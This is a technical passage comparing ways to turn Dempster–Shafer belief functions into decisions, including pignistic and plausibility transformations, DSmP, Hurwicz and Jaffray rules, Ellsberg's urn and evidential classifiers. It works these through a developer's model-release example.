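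General results support Snow's side. Catonini and Lanzani (2022) study a person who learns about the world step by step and is offered a bet after each discovery. They show that the person is safe from a sure loss only if each new belief follows from the previous one by Bayes' rule, under some account, possibly wrong, of how the discoveries come about. No such account can justify raising a's chance from 1/3 to 1/2 after every possible answer.

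*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with pointing out in 1967 that a trader cannot exploit someone merely because their new probabilities depart from Bayes' rule. The trader must also know in advance how the person will react to each possible discovery. This defense doesn't help Smets, because his model specifies exactly how to move the masses.

Smets had already denied the general charge in his 1993 paper, which he describes as being about decisions in several stages. The natural defence within his model is to treat a series of bets as one decision. If you know that the trader will come back tomorrow, you can see today that the two tickets cost 0.625 and will bring in 0.50, so you will refuse them. Using one betting frame and one set of pignistic probabilities for the whole series rules out a sure loss, as it does for simultaneous bets.

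This defence works, but it gives up the answer that Smets wanted for the murder case. Suppose you must decide today whether to pay 0.60 for a Mary ticket tomorrow if Peter is cleared. Under today's probabilities the plan is worth 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.60 = +0.05, so you should commit to it. Once Peter is cleared, the ticket is worth only 0.50 under your updated masses, and you will want to back out. Sticking to the plan means acting as if Mary's probability were 2/3, the Bayesian figure. So you can either follow the plan and bet like a Bayesian on everything you foresaw, or follow the updated masses and accept that your choices over time can add up to a sure loss.

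Snow's charge is therefore correct for someone who bets at the current pignistic probability at every stage, and Smets' denial is correct only for someone who plans every stage at the start. Updating the pignistic probability by Bayes' rule would avoid the problem but make the first equal split permanent and erase the difference between a known chance and ignorance.

A developer who makes one release decision after all the tests are in has no earlier bets to contradict, and so can use the masses without risking this loss. But a developer who signs contracts or buys insurance before a test and revises them afterwards can lose as the onlooker does, even if nobody is trying to exploit the developer.

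## Other formulas that turn a belief function into one probability

A developer who stores the masses, combines all the evidence and converts only once still has to pick a formula. Several researchers accept the conversion but reject splitting each mass equally among the outcomes it covers. Their formulas do not satisfy Smets' linearity axiom, and in the release example they give probabilities of catastrophe from 0.0011 to 0.092. The risk limit of 0.01 lies within that range, so the choice of formula can determine whether to release.

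### The plausibility transformation

Voorbraak proposed this formula in 1989 as a cheap approximation to a belief function. It takes the plausibility of each single outcome and rescales these numbers to total 1:

Pl_P(ω) = Pl(ω) ÷ [sum of the plausibilities of all single outcomes]

In the release example the plausibilities are 0.101 and 0.999, so catastrophe gets 0.101 ÷ 1.100 = 0.092.

Cobb and Shenoy (2003) argue in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models* that this is the correct translation of a belief function, mainly because it agrees with Dempster's rule. Suppose two independent reports each support "safe" with mass 0.5.

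- If the developer combines first, "safe" has a mass of 0.75 and the whole frame has 0.25. The plausibilities are 0.25 for catastrophe and 1 for safe, and 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2.
- If the developer converts first, each report gives catastrophe 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3, which is odds of 1 to 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds to get 1 to 4, which is again 0.2.

The pignistic transformation gave 0.125 and 0.100 for the same two reports. The plausibility transformation avoids this discrepancy because the intersection of two sets contains "catastrophe" only if both sets do. The combined plausibility of a single outcome is therefore the product of its separate plausibilities, rescaled by the same factor for every outcome. Bayes' rule multiplies in the same way.

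This saves a lot of work when the frame is large, since an analyst can carry one number per outcome instead of one per set. It also avoids errors when people convert before combining the evidence. Cobb and Shenoy describe 30 sensors that classify a target as friend or foe. A working sensor is always right, and a broken one gives no information. Ten sensors that work 99% of the time and one that works 90% of the time report "friend", while one 99% sensor and eighteen 90% sensors report "foe". The target can be a foe only if all the "friend" sensors are broken, which has probability 0.01¹⁰ × 0.1 = 10⁻²¹. It can be a friend only if all the "foe" sensors are broken, which has probability 0.01 × 0.1¹⁸ = 10⁻²⁰. "Friend" is therefore ten times as likely, with probability 0.909. Converting each sensor's report by plausibility and then applying Bayes' rule gives the same figure, while converting each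 one pignistically gives "friend" only 0.082.

Smets would have combined the reports first and also reached 0.909. Cobb and Shenoy reply that inference and decisions alternate in practice, so nobody can keep the two levels separate. Their argument is reasonable for a tracking system that acts every second, but weaker for a release decision made once, after all the test results are in.

### The even odds inside the result

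Dempster observed in 1968 that plausibilities behave like likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence under each outcome. A Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities for all outcomes ends up with the likelihoods rescaled to sum to one.

*Decision Making with Consonant Belief Functions* (Cinicioglu, 2014) gives an example in which an enemy fires three missiles, all of the same unknown type. The defences shoot down 70% of missiles of the first type, 50% of the second and 30% of the third, and this time they stop two of the three missiles fired. Starting from equal probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the types probabilities of 0.439, 0.373 and 0.188. Cinicioglu encodes each observation as a belief function, and the plausibility transformation gives the same probabilities whether Dempster's rule or a rule of Walley's combines the observations. The pignistic transformation gives the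 first type 0.488 under Dempster's rule and 0.503 under Walley's. If the three types are equally common, 0.439 is right and both pignistic figures are too high.

The 0.092 in the release example can be read the same way. Suppose both tests pass every safe model, but the strong test also passes 20% of unsafe models and the weaker test passes 50%. If half of the models were unsafe before testing, about 9% of those that passed both tests would still be unsafe, and the incident report raises this only slightly. So 0.092 is the right answer for a developer who thought, before any testing, that release had an even chance of ending in catastrophe. A developer who started at 5% would end at 0.005, and anyone who started below about 9% should release.

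The starting odds also depend on the list of outcomes. With ten levels of demand after a safe release, the plausibility transformation gives catastrophe a probability of just over 0.0100, and with eleven it gives 0.0091, so the decision changes between ten and eleven levels, as it did with BetP. Unlike BetP, which stays between belief and plausibility, the plausibility transformation can fall below belief. With 1,000 safe outcomes, it gives catastrophe 0.0001, a tenth of its belief.

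### Objections to betting with it

Denœux considers the plausibility transformation suitable for approximating a belief function model by a probabilistic one, but knew of no argument for using the result to make decisions. Cobb and Shenoy do use it for decisions. They argue that belief functions lack their own decision theory, but that one can apply Bayesian decision theory to an equivalent probability model. Their argument therefore depends on what "equivalent" means.

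Cobb and Shenoy list four criteria. Converting and then combining must give the same result as combining and then converting. Evidence that doesn't change when combined with itself must convert to a probability that doesn't change either. If combining the evidence with itself forever makes one outcome certain, combining the probability with itself forever must make that outcome certain too. If several outcomes tie in that limit for the evidence, they must also tie for the probability. BetP fails all four, but the criteria concern combination, not the quality of a bet. Cobb and Shenoy conjecture that only the plausibility transformation meets all four. As stated, the conjecture is false. Squaring each plausibility before rescaling also meets them, because the square of a product is the product of the squares. Requiring that ordinary probability distributions stay unchanged rules this out.

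The case of Peter, Paul and Mary shows how the formula can lead to losing bets. The die gives Mary a chance of 1/2, but the formula gives each of the three 1/3 because they all have a plausibility of 0.5. Someone who repeatedly sold tickets on Mary at 0.33 would lose 0.17 per ticket on average. Cobb and Shenoy answer that the pignistic bettor can also lose if the boss always prefers Peter to Paul. But that bettor loses only if the boss has a preference that nobody knew about, while the plausibility bettor loses by ignoring a chance that everybody knew.

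Smets offered a sharper case with 70 hypotheses. The evidence puts 0.30 on the first, 0.01 on the second, and 0.69 on the set containing the second through the last. BetP gives the first 0.30 and the second 0.02. The plausibility transformation gives the first about 0.006 and the second about 0.015, so it ranks the second higher. Cobb and Shenoy defend this ranking by noting that 500 independent pieces of evidence identical to this one would together make the second hypothesis almost certain. But the person deciding has only one piece of evidence, and 30% of the time it establishes the first hypothesis outright.

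*Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* argues that belief and plausibility in Dempster–Shafer theory are not bounds on a true probability, so a result outside them breaks no rule. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it gives no reason to bet at 0.006 on a hypothesis with a belief of 0.30.

The plausibility transformation also makes the probabilities more even when the frame has many elements, because it counts the full mass of a large set for every member. *Flexible categorization using formal concept analysis and Dempster-Shafer theory* (2024) estimates how much importance different agents attach to six financial accounts. For one agent, the main account scores 0.67 under the pignistic transformation and 0.333 under the plausibility transformation. Combining three agents' opinions brings the scores closer, to 0.885 and 0.767.

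Finally, the result can depend on whether an analyst drops a variable before or after converting to probabilities. In one of Cobb and Shenoy's two-variable examples, the probability of one state of the first variable is 0.588 if the analyst drops the second variable before converting, and 0.625 if the analyst converts first and then sums over the second variable. They recommend dropping the variable first in such cases, which is a milder version of Smets's advice about evidence.

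### Sharing ignorance in proportion to support

John Sudano, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, started from the opposite worry, that equal sharing gives unlikely outcomes too much. In *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (Sudano, 2015), which he first presented in 2001, he argues that the evidence available at the time of decision should also guide how the undecided mass is split. His proportional belief rule shares each mass according to the mass that each member already has on its own:

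PrBel(ω) = sum, over all sets A that contain ω, of m(A) × m(ω) ÷ [total mass on the single members of A]

For the release example this is 0.001 + 0.100 × 0.001 ÷ 0.900 = 0.0011, so the developer should release. Sudano's version that shares in proportion to plausibility gives 0.001 + 0.100 × 0.101 ÷ 1.100 = 0.0102, so the developer should hold, though only narrowly. A "self-consistent" version shares in proportion to the final probabilities, which a computer finds by repeating the calculation until the results stop changing. With two outcomes it matches the proportional belief rule.

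Sudano's argument concerns systems with a risk threshold, where an operator has to examine every possibility whose probability exceeds it. Equal sharing keeps many weak candidates above the line. His example is an aircraft that may be friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown, with a threshold of 0.0455:

| | Friend | Neutral | Unknown | Hostile | Shown to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetP | 0.398 | 0.343 | 0.153 | 0.105 | all four |
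| Shares by plausibility | 0.454 | 0.361 | 0.118 | 0.067 | all four |
| Shares by belief | 0.518 | 0.405 | 0.030 | 0.047 | three |
| Self-consistent | 0.542 | 0.387 | 0.032 | 0.039 | friend and neutral |

The shorter list is easier to act on, and the aircraft in Sudano's story probably does belong to a neutral country. But the self-consistent rule takes "hostile" off the screen even though its plausibility is 0.26, which means about a quarter of the evidence does not rule it out. Its low probability mostly reflects a lack of direct evidence for hostility. Dropping "hostile" is the wrong way to err when the threshold is meant to catch a rare and terrible outcome.

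Sudano acknowledges that the split is a guess. He writes that analysts must estimate it "using conjectured rationale" when the evidence mixes measurements with qualitative and deceptive reports. He also proposes using the self-consistent rule when the total belief in single outcomes is high and their total plausibility is low, and falling back on Smets' equal shares when the evidence is thin. In the release example these totals are 0.9 and 1.1, so the developer's decision would depend on the cut-offs, which designers set for each application.

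The proportional belief rule fails when an outcome has no mass of its own. Without the incident report, catastrophe has a mass of 0, so the rule gives it a probability of 0 and the developer should release however terrible the catastrophe would be. The same happens if the only evidence is one weak test that supports "safe" with a mass of 0.01. If no single outcome has any mass, the rule gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

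Dezert and Smarandache (2008), in *A new probabilistic transformation of belief mass assignment*, fix this by adding a small constant ε to each outcome's own mass before sharing. Their rule, DSmP, behaves like the proportional belief rule when ε is tiny and approaches equal shares when ε is large. They intend it mainly for tracking systems that keep several hypotheses and weigh them by probability. In the release example, catastrophe gets a probability of 0.0012 with their usual ε of 0.001 and 0.0102 with an ε of 0.1. The decision changes when ε is about 0.098. Evidence doesn't determine ε, so choosing its value in a release decision means choosing how cautious to be.

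### Cuzzolin's intersection probability

Cuzzolin (2022), in *The intersection probability*, presents a formula that he first found through geometry. He treats a belief function as a point in space, with one coordinate for its value on each set, and the matching plausibility function as another point. The line between them crosses the region where the masses on single outcomes add up to 1, and the crossing point supplies the probability. In numbers, every outcome moves the same fraction β of the way from its belief to its plausibility:

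p(ω) = Bel(ω) + β × [Pl(ω) − Bel(ω)]

β = [1 − sum of the beliefs] ÷ [sum of the gaps between plausibility and belief]

Cuzzolin recommends the intersection probability for people who have only an interval for each outcome and no masses. It adds the same fraction β of each interval's width to its lower bound. If the probability of x lies between 0.2 and 0.8, that of y between 0.4 and 1, and that of z is exactly 0.3, then β is 1/12 and the probabilities are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. Rescaling the upper bounds to sum to 1 would give z 0.14 instead of 0.3. Cuzzolin makes the same objection to another of Sudano's rules, which adds a fixed fraction of each outcome's plausibility to its belief. Sudano states that this rule stays within the bounds, but Cuzzolin shows that it can exceed them.

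With two outcomes, β is always 1/2, so the intersection probability in the release example is 0.051, the same as BetP. More generally, the two are equal when all the sets with more than one member have the same size.

Dezert and Smarandache object that the formula pools all the undecided mass before sharing it, so part of the mass on {A, B} can go to C. The objection is sound. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the culprit comes from a gang of two or a gang of three, and nobody knows which member it would be. All five people have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.5, so the formula gives each of them 0.2. The gang of two then gets 0.4 in total, although its mass is 0.5, and someone who has the masses has no reason to discard that information.

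### One set of masses, two decisions

| Formula | Share of ignorance mass given to catastrophe | P(catastrophe) | Expected utility of release | Better choice | P(John) in the murder case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility transformation | 91% | 0.092 | −8.2 | hold | 0.625 |
| BetP | 50% | 0.051 | −4.1 | hold | 0.727 |
| Intersection probability | 50% | 0.051 | −4.1 | hold | 0.721 |
| Shares by plausibility | 9.2% | 0.0102 | −0.02 | hold | 0.859 |
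| DSmP, ε = 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.0012 | +0.88 | release | 0.999 |
| Shares by belief | 0.1% | 0.0011 | +0.89 | release | 1 |

The formulas give probabilities across nearly the whole interval from 0.001 to 0.101. In the murder case, the proportional belief rule gives John a probability of 1 of being guilty, because he is the only suspect with a mass of his own, even though there is a 52% chance that the evidence does not single him out.

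### Scoring a formula by its confidence

Much of the engineering literature ranks these formulas by *probabilistic information content*, or PIC, which Sudano introduced. For n outcomes,

PIC = 1 + [sum of p(ω) × log₂ p(ω)] ÷ log₂ n

The probabilistic information content (PIC) of a distribution is 0 when all the outcomes are equally likely and 1 when one of them is certain. Dezert and Smarandache use it to argue for DSmP. With masses of 0.3 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.6 on the set {A, B}, A gets 0.5625 from the plausibility transformation (PIC 0.011), 0.60 from BetP (PIC 0.029) and 0.75 from DSmP as ε shrinks to 0 (PIC 0.189).

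PIC depends only on the probabilities a formula produces, not on the evidence behind them. For the bent coin, certainty of heads and certainty of tails would both get the highest score. In the release example, PIC is 0.56 for the plausibility transformation, 0.71 for BetP and 0.99 for the proportional belief rule, so a developer who chose the formula with the highest PIC would release.

Han, Dezert and colleagues tested the criterion in *Is Entropy Enough to Evaluate the Probability Transformation Approach of Belief Function?* by searching the credal set for the distribution with the highest PIC. On Sudano's aircraft data, this raised the PIC from 0.093 for BetP to 0.481, with "friend" at 0.73. On simpler data, the results were unreasonable. With masses of 0.1000001 on A, 0.1 on B and the rest on {A, B}, the method gives all the undecided mass to A, so a difference of one ten-millionth leads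 to a probability of about 0.9 for A. With a third of the mass on each pair from three outcomes, six distributions tie for the highest PIC, and the most likely outcome is not the same in all of them.

Han and colleagues conclude that PIC is not enough to judge a formula, but still recommend DSmP as a compromise between a high score and the risk of a bad decision. *Hierarchical DSmP transformation for decision-making under uncertainty* (Dezert, Han and colleagues, 2012) develops a version that applies the proportional principle hierarchically. DSmP avoids the ten-millionth problem because it splits the mass almost evenly when the two supports are almost equal. It is still overconfident when one outcome has no support of its own. For example, if a witness who is reliable 40% of the time reports A, the mass is 0.4 on A and 0.6 on the set of both outcomes, and DSmP with an ε of 0.001 gives A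 a probability of 0.9985.

A bettor can lose a lot of money if that confidence is wrong. Suppose the undecided cases split evenly, so that A is true 70% of the time, and the betting follows the rules in Tammet and colleagues' simulations. In the long run, a bettor who uses BetP gains about 9% per round, while one who uses DSmP keeps only 28% of their money each round.

BetP correctly predicts the frequency in those simulations, 0.829, while the plausibility transformation gives 0.778 and the proportional belief rule gives 0.903. But the simulations settled undecided cases with a fair coin. If they had split those cases in the same proportions as the decided ones, the proportional belief rule would have predicted the frequency correctly.

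Which formula is accurate therefore depends on how cases that the evidence leaves undecided turn out. An analyst with a long record of similar cases could check the undecided ones. A developer worried about a catastrophe that has never happened has no such record, and the formulas' mathematical properties cannot replace it.

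## Decision rules that use the whole interval

A developer who sees no reason for any particular split can leave the ignorance mass whole and compare options by the worst and best cases that the evidence allows. Each option then has two values:

lower expected utility = sum, over all sets A, of m(A) × (lowest utility in A)

upper expected utility = sum, over all sets A, of m(A) × (highest utility in A)

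For release, the two values differ only because of the mass on both outcomes together:

| Set | Mass | Lowest utility of release | Highest utility of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.001 | −99 | −99 |
| Safe | 0.899 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 0.100 | −99 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **−9.1** | **0.9** |

These are also the smallest and largest expected utilities over the credal set. Holding the model back has utility 0 in every outcome, so its smallest and largest expected utilities are both 0.

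### The pessimism index

A cautious developer picks the option with the highest lower expected utility, which is holding, at 0, because releasing has a lower value of −9.1. An optimistic developer picks the option with the highest upper expected utility, which is releasing, at 0.9. With only two possible consequences, the cautious developer is in effect comparing the plausibility of catastrophe, 0.101, with the risk limit of 0.01, and the optimist is comparing the belief in catastrophe, 0.001, with the same limit.

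The Hurwicz rule mixes the two values, using a pessimism index α between 0 and 1:

value = α × lower + (1 − α) × upper

For release this is 0.9 − 10α, which is above 0 only when α is below 0.09.

Strat (1990), in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions*, argues that when information is insufficient, no theory can prescribe an action without a further assumption, and he tries to keep that assumption strictly separate from the evidence. According to Denœux, Strat interprets α as the person's own probability that the undecided mass will turn out badly. A developer who releases at α = 0.05 is therefore assuming that 5% of that mass belongs to "catastrophe", and others can see and dispute that assumption.

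More testing makes the choice of index matter less. If the developer adds independent tests that each support "safe" with mass 0.8, the values change as follows:

| Further strong tests passed | Lower value of release | Upper value of release | Release if α is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | −1.02 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | any α |

One proposal that Denœux reviews computes the index from the evidence by setting it equal to the nonspecificity of the masses, scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the release example the index is 0.1, so release is worth −0.1 and the developer narrowly decides to hold. Denœux considers the rule weakly justified. Nonspecificity measures how much is unknown, and it is hard to see why that should equal the chance that the unknown part turns out badly.

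### BetP as a Hurwicz rule

With two consequences, the pignistic rule is a Hurwicz rule whose index depends on the list of outcomes. If the list has j kinds of catastrophe and k safe outcomes, the index is j ÷ (j + k), the share of the ignorance mass that equal sharing gives to "catastrophe". One catastrophe and one safe outcome give an index of 0.5, so a single further test, with its threshold of 0.49, just fails to justify release under BetP. With one catastrophe, ten safe outcomes give an index of 0.091 and eleven give 0.083, on either side of 0.09. This is a simple case of Wilson's theorem.

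The two rules differ when different options have their worst cases in different outcomes. Take a ticket that pays 1 if the bent coin lands heads and another that pays 1 if it lands tails. With an index of 0.7, the Hurwicz rule values each ticket at 0.3. No single probability of heads gives both values, because the two tickets can't each have a 70% chance of losing on the same toss. Strat's reading of the index therefore works for one option at a time, or for release against a sure alternative, but doesn't describe a consistent opinion about the coin. Here the index is better understood as a dislike of unknown odds.

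### Jaffray's axioms

Jaffray gave a more general argument for rules of this kind. He took the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used to justify expected utility and applied them to belief functions over consequences:

- *Completeness and transitivity.* You can rank any two options, and the rankings don't go round in a circle.
- *Independence.* If you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z.
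- *Continuity.* If you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

Someone accepts these axioms exactly when they value an option by multiplying the mass on each set of consequences by some value for that set and adding the results. The axioms don't fix the values of the sets, so a person with ten possible consequences would have to state 1,013 values for the sets with more than one member, which limits the practical use of the result.

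Jaffray therefore added a *dominance* axiom. If the worst consequence in A is at least as good as the worst in B, and the best in A is at least as good as the best in B, then A is at least as good as B. It follows that the value of a set is a Hurwicz mixture of the values of its worst and best members. The index may vary with the pair of consequences, whereas the ordinary Hurwicz rule keeps it constant.

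BetP satisfies the other axioms but violates dominance. Suppose one option pays 1, 2 or 11 and another pays 0, 9 or 10, and you know nothing more about either. The first option's worst and best payoffs are each 1 higher than the second's, so the Hurwicz rule values it exactly 1 higher whatever the index. But BetP splits the probability equally among each option's three payoffs, which gives averages of 4.67 for the first and 6.33 for the second, so it ranks the second higher.

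Jaffray defended the axiom with the argument that Denœux and Shenoy later used against Smets. The two sets could come from acts that pay 1, 2, 11 and 11 in four states against 0, 0, 9 and 10, so that the first act is better in every state. Smets' reply, that the equal split should be made over the states, also works here. But the payoffs could equally have come from three states, with the first act paying 1, 2 and 11 and the second paying 0, 9 and 10. The first act would then be better by 1 in two states and worse by 7 in the other, and it would be quite reasonable to prefer the second. Jaffray's axiom requires the same choice in both cases, so it is convincing only if the set of possible consequences is all that matters, however the states produce them.

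### A price of ignoring the number of states

Jaffray and Wakker (1994), in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, call this view the *neutrality axiom*. Suppose there are three states and you know nothing about which is true. One act pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the others, while another pays 1 in the first two states and 0 in the third. Each act could pay 0 or 1, so neutrality makes them equally good, even though the second is never worse and sometimes better. Jaffray and Wakker accept this as an awkward consequence of complete objectivity. They don't consider it irrational, because the rule treats the worse act as equal to the better one but never ranks it higher.

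The drawback can be serious when safety is at stake. Suppose the developer's mass of 0.001 covers two kinds of catastrophe, a cyberattack and a biological attack, without favouring either. Suppose also that an engineer offers a safeguard that would certainly prevent the cyberattack.

| | Release without safeguard | Release with safeguard | Most the developer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower expected utility | −9.1 | −9.1 | 0 |
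| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | −4.1 | −4.05 | 0.05 |
| BetP on three outcomes | −5.77 | −2.38 | 3.38 |

The cautious developer would pay nothing for the safeguard, because a biological attack is still possible and the worst case is unchanged. The developer could first discard any option that another one beats, and would then choose the safeguard if it were free. At a cost of 0.01 this step no longer helps, and the cautious developer would reject the safeguard. BetP gives the safeguard a positive value because it counts the kinds of catastrophe. That value, 3.38, depends on how the developer lists them, but a positive value is surely closer to the truth than 0.

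### Ellsberg's urn

The interval rules work better when someone prefers known odds to unknown ones. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls, with 30 red and the other 60 black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single probability distribution can justify both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black. Yellow appears in both of the other bets, so preferring "black or yellow" requires black to be more probable than red. As a belief function, the urn has a mass of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on the set {black, yellow}, and the values of a ticket that pays 1 are:

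| Winning colours | Lower | Upper | BetP | Hurwicz, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Black | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Red or yellow | 0.333 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.533 |
| Black or yellow | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

BetP makes each pair a tie, while any index above 0.5 gives the common pattern.

The pattern breaks Savage's *sure-thing principle*, by which a prize that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Adding a prize on yellow to the bets on red and black turns them into the other two bets, and people switch their preference. Jaffray and Wakker keep the principle only for events to which the evidence gives a definite probability. Yellow has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 2/3, so the weaker principle does not cover it. They prove that, given the neutrality axiom and continuity, a person's preferences satisfy this weaker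 principle exactly when the value of each option is a mass-weighted sum over sets. Someone who prefers known odds can therefore still follow a systematic rule. This is a stronger objection to Smets than the behaviour itself, since he was describing an ideal reasoner.

Denœux and Shenoy discuss two other urns that show how well the Hurwicz rule can describe behaviour. One holds n balls, of which exactly one is red and the rest are of five other colours in unknown proportions. In informal experiments, everyone bet on red when n was 7 or less, and several people switched to another colour from 8 onwards. Someone following BetP would already switch at 7. Under the Hurwicz rule, someone who switches at 8 has an index between 0.83 and 0.86.

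In the other case, people choose between two urns of 1,000 numbered balls and win a prize for drawing number 687. One urn has exactly one ball of each number, and the numbers in the other are unknown. Many people chose the unknown urn. The Hurwicz rule values a bet on it at 1 − α, which exceeds 0.001 for all but the most extreme pessimists, so the same person can avoid unknown odds in Ellsberg's urn and seek them here. But the rule gives the same value to a bet that the ball from the unknown urn will *not* be number 687, and few people would value the two bets equally.

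### When the index is itself vague

Denœux and Shenoy also drop the assumption that a person can state an exact index. In their theory, each ticket pays either the best or the worst prize, and the person compares a ticket whose odds are completely unknown with tickets that have a known chance of winning the best prize. One person might prefer the unknown ticket to any known chance up to 0.2, prefer any known chance from 0.3 upwards, and be unable to decide in between. The value of the unknown ticket is then the interval from 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to an index between 0.7 and 0.8.

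The value of any option is again a mass-weighted sum, this time of intervals. One option is better than another if both ends of its interval are at least as high, and the two are incomparable if one interval lies strictly inside the other. Denœux and Shenoy, unlike Jaffray, use Dempster's rule to reduce gambles with several stages, so their theory fits the way evidence theory combines evidence. It can require many judgements, up to 24 numbers for four prizes. The dominance axiom reduces this to 14, and using a constant pair of indices reduces it to 4.

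To decide whether to release, a developer only has to judge whether the index is above or below 0.09, which is easier than naming a number. For the person above, release is worth between −7.1 and −6.1, so holding is better. If a developer's index lies between 0.05 and 0.2, release is worth between −1.1 and 0.4, and the developer cannot rank it against holding.

### Rules that leave options unranked

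A developer who will not state an index at all can still discard some options. Denœux describes three rules from the theory of imprecise probabilities:

- *Interval dominance* discards an option if another option's lower expected utility is above its upper one.
- *Maximality* discards an option if some other option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set.
- *E-admissibility* keeps an option only if at least one distribution in the credal set makes it the best of all.

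Denœux applies these rules to the investor's stocks. The evidence now puts a mass of 0.4 on scenario 1, 0.2 on scenarios 1 and 2 together, 0.1 on scenario 3, and 0.3 on all three together.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Lower | Upper | BetP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 31.8 |
| Stock 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 43.8 |
| Stock 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 2.8 | 49.7 | 21.8 |
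| Stock 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22.3 | 49.3 | 33.4 |

Interval dominance rules out no stocks, because every upper value is above 30.2, the highest lower value. Maximality rules out more because it compares two stocks under the same probability distribution. Stock 2 beats stock 4 by at least 0.4 and stock 3 by at least 5.1, so both are ruled out, but it could lose to stock 1 by up to 1.2. E-admissibility also keeps stocks 1 and 2. Stock 1 is best if, for example, scenario 1 has a probability of 0.6 and scenario 3 has 0.4, since stock 1 is then worth 31.4 and stock 2 is worth 30.2.

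Stock 2 has both the highest lower value and the highest upper value, so the Hurwicz rule selects it whatever the index. Maximality and E-admissibility have a stricter test for rejecting an option, and both keep stock 1 because a few distributions are unfavourable to stock 2.

These two rules can also give different results. Suppose you can have 0.40 in cash, a ticket that pays 1 if the bent coin lands heads, or a ticket that pays 1 if it lands tails. The cash beats the heads ticket if the probability of heads is below 0.4 and beats the tails ticket if it is above 0.6, so maximality keeps the cash. No single probability makes the cash better than both tickets, so E-admissibility discards it. Yet a cautious person would choose the cash, because each ticket might be worth nothing.

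None of these rules eliminates either option in the release decision. The developer must still do something, and holding the model back is also a choice. If the developer holds the model whenever the rule gives no answer, the outcome is the same as under the cautious rule, and if the developer releases it, the outcome is the same as under the optimistic rule. The default therefore determines the decision, and a developer who never states it has hidden the most important assumption.

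Denœux and Shenoy accept that a person who must choose between incomparable options might do so arbitrarily. That can be costly over several choices. An investor who follows maximality may swap stock 2 for stock 1, since the two are incomparable, and then swap stock 1 for stock 2 minus a fee of 1, since those are incomparable too. The investor ends up with the original stock and 1 less. To avoid this, the investor has to remember past choices and refuse any trade that returns a worse version of something given up earlier.

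An unranked pair is useful only while there is time to act before the deadline, because it shows the developer that the present evidence doesn't settle the question and that further tests might. A pignistic value of −4.1, by contrast, looks like a firm verdict against release.

### Classifiers that may answer with several classes

Image and pattern classifiers are useful for testing these rules because they can name several classes when uncertain. In *Making Set-Valued Predictions in Evidential Classification*, Ma and Denœux (2019) compared nine rules on the outputs of a neural network that assigns a mass to each class and to the whole frame. In one group of rules, the options are single classes, and the rule returns every class it does not discard. In the other group, which includes the pignistic and cautious rules, each set of classes is an option with its own utility.

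The main test used 625 cases in three classes, with five-fold cross-validation repeated five times. A correct single answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0.1 or 0.2. The score for an answer naming a set of classes depended on a setting for tolerance of imprecision. At a tolerance of 0.8, naming two classes, one of them correct, scored 0.82 or 0.84.

| Rule | Average utility, tolerance 0.8 | Share of single-class answers, tolerance 0.8 | Average utility, tolerance 0.9 |
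|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9043 | 69.7% | 0.9339 |
| Optimistic | 0.9032 | 70.1% | 0.9319 |
| Pignistic | 0.9028 | 69.6% | 0.9325 |
| Interval dominance | 0.9191 | 97.4% | 0.9192 |
| Maximality | 0.9191 | 97.4% | 0.9192 |

The pignistic and cautious rules give almost the same results here. The results depend on the utility assigned to an imprecise answer, which the person using the classifier chooses. When sets are allowed as answers and have their own utilities, a classifier that uses BetP also returns a set instead of a single class in 30% of cases.

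The rules differed more when Ma and Denœux trained the network on clean artificial data and then added random noise to the test cases. Every rule's utility fell quickly as the noise grew, but the optimistic rule did worse than most because it kept giving single answers. The cautious rule made the fewest errors. In another test, where the network's masses were less specific, the optimistic and Hurwicz rules did best, and the cautious rule did relatively badly because it named too many classes. Ma and Denœux recommend the most cautious rules for highly uncertain environments. The largest loss from an error in their experiments was 0.9 units, so we can learn little from them about decisions where the loss from one error is a hundred times the gain.

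### Networks that predict with BetP and report the width

Machine learning systems that keep both of Smets' levels use BetP to choose an answer and the interval to warn of uncertainty. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) describes image classifiers of this kind, made by replacing only the last layer of an existing network. Because 100 classes have about 10³⁰ subsets, the new layer covers only the single classes and a limited number of larger sets, chosen by finding the classes that overlap most in the training data.

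In one example with three classes, the masses are 0.5 on the first class, 0.1 on the third and 0.4 on the first and second together. BetP gives the first class 0.7, with an interval from 0.5 to 0.9. An ordinary network that outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would make the same prediction but give no interval.

When Manchingal and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool the classifiers, an ordinary network gave wrong answers with 99.01% and 96.74% confidence, while theirs had confidence of 32.59% and 48.25%. This example doesn't test the interval, because confidence is a single probability. Two other results are better evidence for the interval. Its width depends much less on the confidence score than the entropy of BetP does, and it was especially good at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones on a difficult test with ImageNet photographs. Manchingal and colleagues report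 that the widths were small on familiar images and varied much more on photographs of house numbers and landscapes that the network had not trained on.

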